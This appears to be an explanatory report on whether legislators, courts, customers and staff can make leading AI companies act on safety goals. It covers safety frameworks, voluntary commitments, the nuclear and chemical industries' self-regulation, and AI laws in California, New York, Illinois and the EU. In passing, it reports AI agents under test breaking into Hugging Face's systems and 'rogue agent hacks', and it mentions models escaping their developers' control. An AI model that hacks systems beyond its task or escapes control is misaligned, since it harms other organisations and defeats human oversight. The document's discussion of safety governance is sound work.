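# Can the largest AI companies be made to act on safety goals set by others?

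## Why the question arises, and what would count as success

A handful of companies train and sell the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. AI safety is the effort to keep these systems from doing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them, they fail, or they pursue aims that nobody intended. Much of that work can happen only inside the companies, which have the models, the computers and many of the specialists. Others who care about the outcome, including legislators, judges, customers, campaigners and some of the companies' own staff, therefore have to get the companies to act. People disagree about how far they can do so once safety becomes expensive.

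The largest developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are major backers of some of them, supplying money and computing power.

### How large the companies are

Investors valued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Its sales at the end of that month ran at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months before (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That is a pace of $68 billion a year. Anthropic went public on 19 November and was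 worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading. For comparison, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) gives about $1.95 trillion for SpaceX and $3.8 trillion for Microsoft.

SpaceX's value includes its rocket and satellite internet businesses, but AI now brings in more than half of its revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts AI revenue at $7.56 billion out of $14.6 billion in the third quarter. Some of that AI revenue comes from Anthropic and Google, which lease computing capacity from SpaceX while competing with it.

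The companies have promised to spend even larger sums. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, or some thirteen years of revenue at its present pace, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Alphabet, Google's parent, has signed contracts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times the total of a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. These totals are hard to compare because Meta's includes consumer hardware and data-centre leases that have yet to begin and run for up to thirty years, while Alphabet's includes payments for content. Plans for the current year are firmer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026 at $720–740 billion.

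Wealth on this scale makes many penalties look small. A fine of $100 million equals about thirteen hours of Anthropic's revenue. The commitments also make delay expensive, since the companies must pay for data centres whether or not the next model is on sale. But the same commitments make the companies depend heavily on lenders, shareholders and suppliers, whom they cannot easily risk upsetting. IT之家 notes that Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, now spend more cash than they bring in, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it had to rent computing power at short notice.

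### Why nobody can go back to the start

It would be simpler to have companies that wanted safety from the beginning, but it is far too late to shape the aims, people and rules that Google, Meta and Microsoft started with. They grew rich on search advertising, social networks and office software before most of the public had heard of AI safety, and their founders did not have it in mind when they decided who would hold power in the companies. A 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, about the ties between AI companies and their critics, cited Mark Zuckerberg's view that AI would turn out fine and that warnings of human extinction were "irresponsible".

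DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are a harder case because people worried about AI founded all three. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. His co-founder Demis Hassabis said that as superintelligence came closer, it might be best to pause and study the systems in minute detail. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the founders hoped to gather the talent in one careful laboratory so nobody would have to hurry. OpenAI's founders, including Musk, set it up as a nonprofit and warned in their first public statement how much human-level AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly". But OpenAI became a competitor to DeepMind, and its founding probably set off the race that DeepMind's founders had wanted to avoid. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found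 Anthropic as a more cautious alternative. It raised $580 million, mostly, according to the essay, from people convinced by its safety pitch.

Two years later *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, described how companies move away from such beginnings. The next generation of models would cost on the order of $100 billion. A laboratory can raise that much only if a technology giant owns it or it looks normal to ordinary investors, so it comes under pressure to drop its unusual rules even when nobody inside has changed their mind. The essay's main example was OpenAI, which had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI. As costs and competition grew, it could no longer keep the promise, and the team's leader, Jan Leike, resigned.

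That is one writer's argument, not a measurement, and part of the forecast was wrong. The writer doubted in Interconnects that Anthropic could thrive as an independent company, but Anthropic is now worth more than ten times what OpenAI was when the essay appeared. It got there by one of the two routes the essay described, though, and it now answers to public shareholders every quarter for its growth, margins and price cuts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) notes that the founders still have control. That may slow the drift, but it also makes Anthropic's good intentions depend on a few people continuing to hold them.

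Dissatisfied researchers could leave and start again, as Anthropic's founders did, but Interconnects warned that each split takes longer to recover from than the last. Rising costs since then support this warning. The $580 million that Anthropic raised in its early days would cover less than three days of SpaceX's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

### What it means to make a company act

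The remaining option is to put pressure on existing companies. An outside safety goal is a safety aim chosen by someone other than the company's leadership, such as a legislature, court, customer, campaign or group of employees. Employees count as outsiders here because they do not run the company. A lever is any means by which people who do not run a company can change what it does.

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A company might only publish a statement endorsing the idea, or it might comply and run the tests because it fears a fine. If its leaders come to believe in the tests and would keep running them even if the law were repealed, the legislature has persuaded them.

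Outsiders can easily confuse conviction, compliance and mere talk, since a company that believes in a safety goal and one that only talks about it issue much the same statements. Which of the three outsiders need depends on the goal. Compliance is enough when they can specify what they want and check whether it happened. It is a poor substitute for conviction when the decisions that matter are ones nobody foresaw, such as how hard to look for a fault in a model three days before its launch. Even statements without action have some use, because critics can hold a company to them later.

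The four tests below are for judging whether outsiders made a company act. They are this report's own and do not come from the literature.

- The action costs the company something. The cost may be money, a later launch, a weaker product or information that it would rather keep. Companies take many precautions for their own sake, because a chatbot that insults customers loses sales, and a precaution that pays for itself reveals little about anyone's influence.
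- It would not have happened without the pressure. Nobody can observe the world in which the pressure was absent, so the evidence is indirect: the timing, the conduct of rivals who faced no such pressure, internal documents, the testimony of staff. A goal that merely describes what the company already did fails here, however solemnly everyone signs it.
- It lasts. There is no natural number of months. A fair demand is that the change has outlived at least one occasion on which dropping it would have paid, such as a bad quarter, a new chief executive or a rival's release.
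- Outsiders can check it. Someone whom the company cannot dismiss has to be able to find out whether the thing happened.

Real cases will often pass some of these tests and fail others. A company that delays a launch for a month after a public outcry has borne a cost, and might not have delayed otherwise, but nothing ensures that it will wait next time. The tests are also strict enough to miss some real influence. A conversation that changes an executive's mind may do more good than a statute, yet leave no evidence that outsiders could check. The tests don't measure whether the goal was wise, so if outsiders compelled a company to do something useless, that would still count as influence.

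### Why companies refuse, and what changes their minds

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done, and the agent who does it knows more about the work and has other interests. For example, a householder who hires a builder does not know beforehand how good he is, and she cannot see afterwards what lies behind the plaster, where he can save money by using cheap pipes. People who want an AI company to be careful likewise do not know what its unreleased models can do and cannot watch how thoroughly its staff test them.

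In one respect, legislatures and campaigners are in a weaker position than a householder, who chooses her builder, pays him and can dismiss him. They did not hire OpenAI and cannot replace it with another firm that has the same models. The directors and shareholders who do have such powers are also principals, and they may want growth more than caution. An AI company therefore has several principals at once, with different wishes and very unequal means of enforcing them.

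The usual remedy is to arrange matters so that the agent's own interest points the right way. For a company that cares about nothing except its own interest, a short condition from the economics of law enforcement describes when this succeeds. The company complies when

C < pS + R

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone catches and punishes the company if it refuses, S is the size of the penalty, and R is everything else it loses by refusing, such as customers, staff or reputation.

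An example with invented figures shows how the terms combine. A safety test would delay a launch and cost the company $1 billion. Skipping it would lose the company $300 million of business and carry a one-in-ten chance of a $2 billion penalty. The right-hand side is then $200 million plus $300 million, half the cost of the test, so the company skips it. If inspectors and prosecutors raise the chance of punishment to four in ten, the right-hand side becomes $1.1 billion and the company runs the test. Raising the penalty to $8 billion while the chance stays at one in ten would in theory have the same effect, but a fine that large is harder to enact and collect.

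The chance p depends on both whether someone discovers the refusal and whether someone is then willing to punish it, which people often treat as one question. If the chance of discovery is 50% and the chance of punishment after discovery is 20%, p is 10%, as in the example. Excellent inspectors therefore achieve little if the government will not prosecute. R also depends on discovery, because customers cannot leave over a refusal they never hear about.

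The condition simplifies in other ways that matter later. A company acts on its leaders' estimates of these quantities, so a penalty that no court has ever imposed may have very little influence on them. C depends on what competitors do, because a delay costs more when rivals do not wait, which is how a race dynamic develops. People within a company also have different interests, and a fine may fall on shareholders years after the executives who made the decision have sold their stock and left. Pure self-interest is a harsh assumption, since leaders who care somewhat about safety will bear some costs without being pressed. It is useful here because it describes the case where goodwill has run out and only pressure remains.

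Every lever works by changing these terms, who makes the decision, or what that person wants. Lowering C is the gentlest method. If researchers invent a cheaper test, C may fall so close to zero that every company adopts the test at once. That would improve safety, but it would be almost no evidence of whether outsiders can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. The table gives each lever's main effect, though most levers affect more than one term.

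| Lever | Who can use it | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and enforce laws | Legislatures, regulators | S and p |
| Sue | People whom a product has harmed, public prosecutors | S, and p where a court forces out internal documents |
| Set technical standards | Standards bodies, groups of companies | p, by giving inspectors and judges a yardstick |
| Insure, or refuse to | Insurance companies | R, through dearer or missing cover |
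| Invest on conditions | Shareholders, lenders | R, or who decides if the money carries votes |
| Sell on conditions | Makers of chips, owners of data centres | R |
| Buy elsewhere | Consumers, businesses, governments | R |
| Compete on safety or on speed | Rival companies | C, downwards or upwards |
| Build safety tools, or work with the company on them | Researchers, engineers, outside testers | C, and p if the testers may publish |
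| Take a job there, or steer talent elsewhere | Employees, applicants, teachers | Who decides, and R |
| Argue, spread ideas, praise and shame | Researchers, writers, friends and family, the public | What the decision-makers want, and R |

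## The case for relying on promises and self-interest

The least coercive way to influence the companies is to let them make promises and rely on their self-interest in keeping them. People who favour this think that safety can win customers, that accidents are bad for business, and that outsiders can hold a company to a public promise. In the condition C < pS + R, they expect R, the loss of customers, staff and reputation, to have most of the effect of a fine, and they expect C to fall as companies copy one another's methods.

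Anthropic has made the argument most explicitly. In September 2023 it published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a company's own set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, that these would grow into an industry standard, and that legislators might draw on them. The company calls this a "race to the top", in which companies gain by strengthening their safeguards instead of cutting them. It also expected the policy to influence its own staff. If a model cannot launch until certain safeguards are ready, the people who want to launch it have a reason to get them built.

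Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's example in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Some also built filters like Anthropic's, which scan users' requests and the model's answers and block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require the leading developers to publish such frameworks. It is unclear how much of this Anthropic caused. The British government gave OpenAI and Google another reason to write their frameworks when it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

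Self-interest is a stronger motive where an accident is visible and customers care about it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI wants businesses to buy its models to defend their networks, and Fortune (2026) reported that it sees these sales as a critical source of revenue. A reputation for breaking into other people's computers would put those sales at risk. The motive is weaker for harms that customers cannot see or trace to a particular product. It is also too weak for the very largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns, even when the damage to others is far greater.

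Promises also have practical advantages over law. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try out different approaches and apply the same rules in countries with different legal systems. And a promise strengthens objections from inside a company. An employee who objects to a launch usually has only an opinion about what would be prudent, but can cite a rule if the company has published one.

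### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because the company has since had to use the framework's strictest level. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. For hacking, the process works as follows.

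1. OpenAI writes down in advance what would make a model dangerous. A model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when someone gives it only a broad goal.
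2. Staff test the model during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests of a model called Astra, which got a perfect score on a set of exercises in exploiting known flaws. The model might have met those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI made a new set from twenty more recent ones. Experts also found that Astra could build a web page that breaks out of the browser and runs commands on the visitor's computer.
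3. The level determines the safeguards. For a High model, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and put strong barriers against misuse in place before release. For a Critical model it needs safeguards during development as well, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what standard those safeguards have to meet.
4. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

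OpenAI writes the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and decides what to do about it. Nobody outside the company and its board has a vote at any of these steps.

Judging the risk has turned out to be harder than the companies expected. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company in more of a hurry could have decided from the same evidence that they were unnecessary.

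A company can also easily amend its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the Trust helps choose its directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

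When its practice has conflicted with its policy in small ways, Anthropic has usually changed the policy. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four minor breaches, which it still lists on its website (Anthropic, 2026). One set of tests, for instance, had finished three days late. The company dealt with three of the four breaches partly by rewriting the policy, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it first applied its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of protections for more capable models. That same month it stopped requiring the standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question came mainly from members of the public using unguarded models, and that few employees could steal one. That argument is reasonable, and the company was honest to publish the breaches.

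### The White House and Seoul promises

Governments have also obtained promises from many companies at once. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to accept eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and research into social harms. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, but Musk's xAI never did. The companies agreed to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

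Wang and colleagues checked what the sixteen signatories had done. They divided the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

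The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report faults. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. By contrast, every company published what its models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since publishing capabilities is also advertising.

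A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. The companies had never promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Some of the scoring was generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many of them because they make no such products. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show what the promises changed. The best companies may already have been doing much of what they were credited for. The researchers recommend that companies report on each commitment within months and state what they would not have done without it.

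In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. This time all the largest developers took part, including xAI. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that set out the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

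The largest developers all published something by the deadline, although xAI's document was only a draft. Several smaller signatories, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, did not. Williams and Freund count twelve companies, including Anthropic, that had adopted frameworks by early 2026, which would leave at least eight of the twenty signatories without one. Publishing a document is easy, however, and does not show that a company would refuse to build a valuable model. The events of 2026 came closer to testing whether a company would refuse.

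### What happened when the promises became expensive

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophes unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Existing protections remain in the first group, but the second now includes security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state, which Anthropic had earlier planned to require of itself at higher capability levels.

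Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly accelerate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, until Anthropic can make an equally strong case for its own. But it has no duty to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the race dynamic that people fear.

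Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered, and governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher safeguards were beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which concluded that the strictest level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the careless ones would set the pace. An executive told *TIME*, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

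These are serious arguments, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless rivals went on, had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. By the test of durability, a commitment that a company drops because it expects pressure is worse than one it breaks under pressure, since outsiders never learn how much pressure the company would have withstood.

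Observers disagree about how much was lost. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned. Williams and Freund were also alarmed at first but became more favourable. They note that the policy had always contained an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also think the old pledge discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered a costly pause. They think it is better for the company to drop a promise openly than to keep one it will not honour. But they fault Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was binding, and they worry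 that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report in which it has to explain why it considers the remaining risk justified. Williams and Freund welcome both but point out that the company still grades its own performance. Anthropic has amended the policy four more times since February. One amendment gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Another reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see unredacted reports from all ordinary staff to at least 200 people. An April amendment made clear that the company may also pause in cases its commitments do not cover. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in July, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such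 cases. This wording gives outsiders some indication of the company's intentions, but they cannot enforce it.

OpenAI had earlier allowed for what competitors might do. Its original framework ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). When it rewrote the framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Both companies, though they disagree about much else, had thus made their promises depend on what others do.

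Yet OpenAI did slow down in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. On 18 August, Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a more general halt.

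The company's own account confirms the halt but describes a narrower one than the headlines did. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models meant for release. Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI later explained that it had paused after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. The Preparedness Framework governed the restrictions on Astra, but an accident seems to have prompted the pause.

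Whether OpenAI followed its own framework to the letter is debatable. The framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard of safeguards. OpenAI continued Astra work that met its new controls, which complied with the rule only if those controls amounted to the required standard. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was indeed Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

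The pause set back OpenAI's research, and the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI was also keen to sell Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, but at first it gave only a small group of testers access to them. However, OpenAI set the terms itself, and almost everything outsiders know about the pause comes from its own statements.

On 2 September, before the broader pledges to slow down that autumn, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training because of incidents with rogue agents. Its old pledge to pause had ended six months earlier. So only one of the two companies had a written duty to halt, but both stopped after alarming incidents. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that fear of another accident moved the companies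 more than the wording of their promises did. That supports the appeal to self-interest, at least for the kinds of accident that have already caused embarrassment.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries asked for trust in their own rules before AI companies did. Two American industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours that every member had to adopt. At first the programme had no independent inspections, and the association did not expel members who ignored the codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical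 firms, using the official toxic emissions figures that American plants have to report and weighting each chemical by how harmful it is. After the programme began, members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly.

King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. Membership improves a firm's reputation whether or not it follows the code, so firms with poor records have reason to join but little reason to change. Outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, so the careful ones get no reward. The study compares firms that chose to join with firms that chose not to, and the two groups may have differed in ways the emissions figures do not capture. But it is direct evidence against the hope that shared codes and firms' example to one another will be enough alone.

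The nuclear industry's experience was better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how teams of INPO experts and staff from other operators inspected each plant, wrote a confidential report and gave the plant a grade. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learned how their plants compared, in front of peers whose professional opinion they could not ignore. Each operator had a stake in how the others behaved, because a second serious accident anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country.

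Yet INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the company's leadership, and the leaders left. Rees concludes that peer pressure worked because a regulator with the power to close plants backed it. His evidence comes mostly from interviews and case histories, and the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

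| What INPO had | Do the largest AI developers have it? |
|---|---|
| A shared fate: one accident could close every plant | In part. A disaster could bring strict rules for all of them, but after a smaller accident customers can simply move to a rival |
| Common standards and inspectors from outside the plant | No. Each company writes its own framework and judges its own results |
| Grades that the chief executives saw in front of their peers | Hardly. Academics have scored public documents, but the companies do not grade one another |
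| A regulator that could shut a plant | Not in the same form. The laws of California, New York and the EU require frameworks, which is far from licensing each model as the regulator licensed reactors |
| Little competition between members | No. They compete for the same customers, staff and investors |

The companies' present arrangements therefore look more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares six ways of governing AI, including the rules for medical devices, and rates voluntary commitments the weakest in design. The ratings are one analyst's, but they use a sensible definition of accountability, which requires that others can observe the conduct and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. The companies' frameworks allow some observation but give such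 a body very little power to do either.

Some of the gaps would be fairly easy to close. The Frontier Model Forum already publishes technical advice on putting safety frameworks into practice, and its members could give it inspectors. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a company, would serve much the same purpose. Rivalry is a harder problem. When INPO began, most American electricity companies were local monopolies with regulated prices, so an operator lost no customers by spending money on safety or teaching its neighbours what it had learned. An AI company that uses a fifth more computing power for monitoring is at a disadvantage until its competitors do the same. Even without that competitive pressure, the operator of Peach Bottom changed only when a regulator intervened.

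## The case for binding law

The owner of Peach Bottom gave in to a regulator that had already shut the plant. Supporters of binding law want someone to hold similar power over the largest AI developers. Their argument has four premises.

Companies underinvest in preventing harms that fall on others, which economists call externalities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves the world $1 billion, five times its cost. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, the precaution saves it just $100 million, and it will skip the precaution if it considers only its own finances.

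A company can also withdraw a promise on its own, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but it cannot repeal a law without the legislature.

A law binds rivals equally, so it addresses Anthropic's fear of pausing alone. A company loses less by delaying when its competitors have to wait too. A chief executive can therefore sincerely ask for a rule while refusing to follow it alone.

Finally, few bodies other than the state can stop a release that a company's leaders have decided on. A board can overrule its chief executive, and a supplier can refuse to provide computing power, but neither has to act or answer to the public.

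These premises support some kinds of law much better than others. A law that lets each company choose its own precautions does not put rivals on equal terms, and a law whose only penalty is a fine does not stop a release.

### Three designs

A disclosure rule makes a company publish facts, such as the results of its safety tests, and leaves readers to judge them. It needs few officials and works mainly through R, since customers, investors and staff can react to what they learn. It achieves nothing if the company discloses a danger and nobody reacts.

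A second kind of law requires a company to write its own plan for managing risks and then follow it. Food-safety law, for example, often requires a factory to identify the points where its food could become contaminated and show inspectors how it controls each of them. This approach suits an industry whose engineers know more than its regulators. However, a company with a demanding plan has more rules to break than one with a vague plan, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. Rivals may also end up with very different duties.

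Under licensing, or pre-release approval, a company cannot sell a product until an authority has approved it, as with aircraft and medicines. The company has to show that the product is safe, whereas under the other designs the state has to show that something went wrong. Approval delays safe products as well as dangerous ones, and the authority needs enough experts to understand what it approves. The authority may also be too cautious, because the public blames officials for a disaster they allowed but rarely notices a useful product they held up.

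### What the laws require

Neither the American states nor the European Union (EU) license AI models. Their laws combine disclosure with risk plans.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's or user's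 control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, but the framework must explain how it sets them, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses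 statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An early version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Amendments also lowered the $10 million maximum penalty and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a later Assembly analysis.

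New York followed the same course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. But New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it charges large developers fees to pay for their own oversight, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that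 know more about their business than it does.

Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, will require an independent auditor to check a developer's compliance every year, the first such rule in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Checking compliance is not quite the same as checking whether the developer's models are safe.

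The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, test the model (including by simulated attack), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. To reduce risk, California only requires a company to follow its own plan. Article 93 of the Act also lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

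A Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, companies decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office on each model they put on the market. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show some other way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. PPC Land reported when the code was new that the AI Office could write its own common rules if the code proved inadequate.

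The United States has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published a blueprint the day after the order. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted Congress to write the three state laws into federal law, then override the states, and strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. The heads of the AI companies have since signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments.

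| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts January 2027 | No, starts January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Yes |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Large frontier developers, on California's model | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ calculations |
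| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and incidents | The same, with incident reports in 72 hours | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Document and test models, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents |
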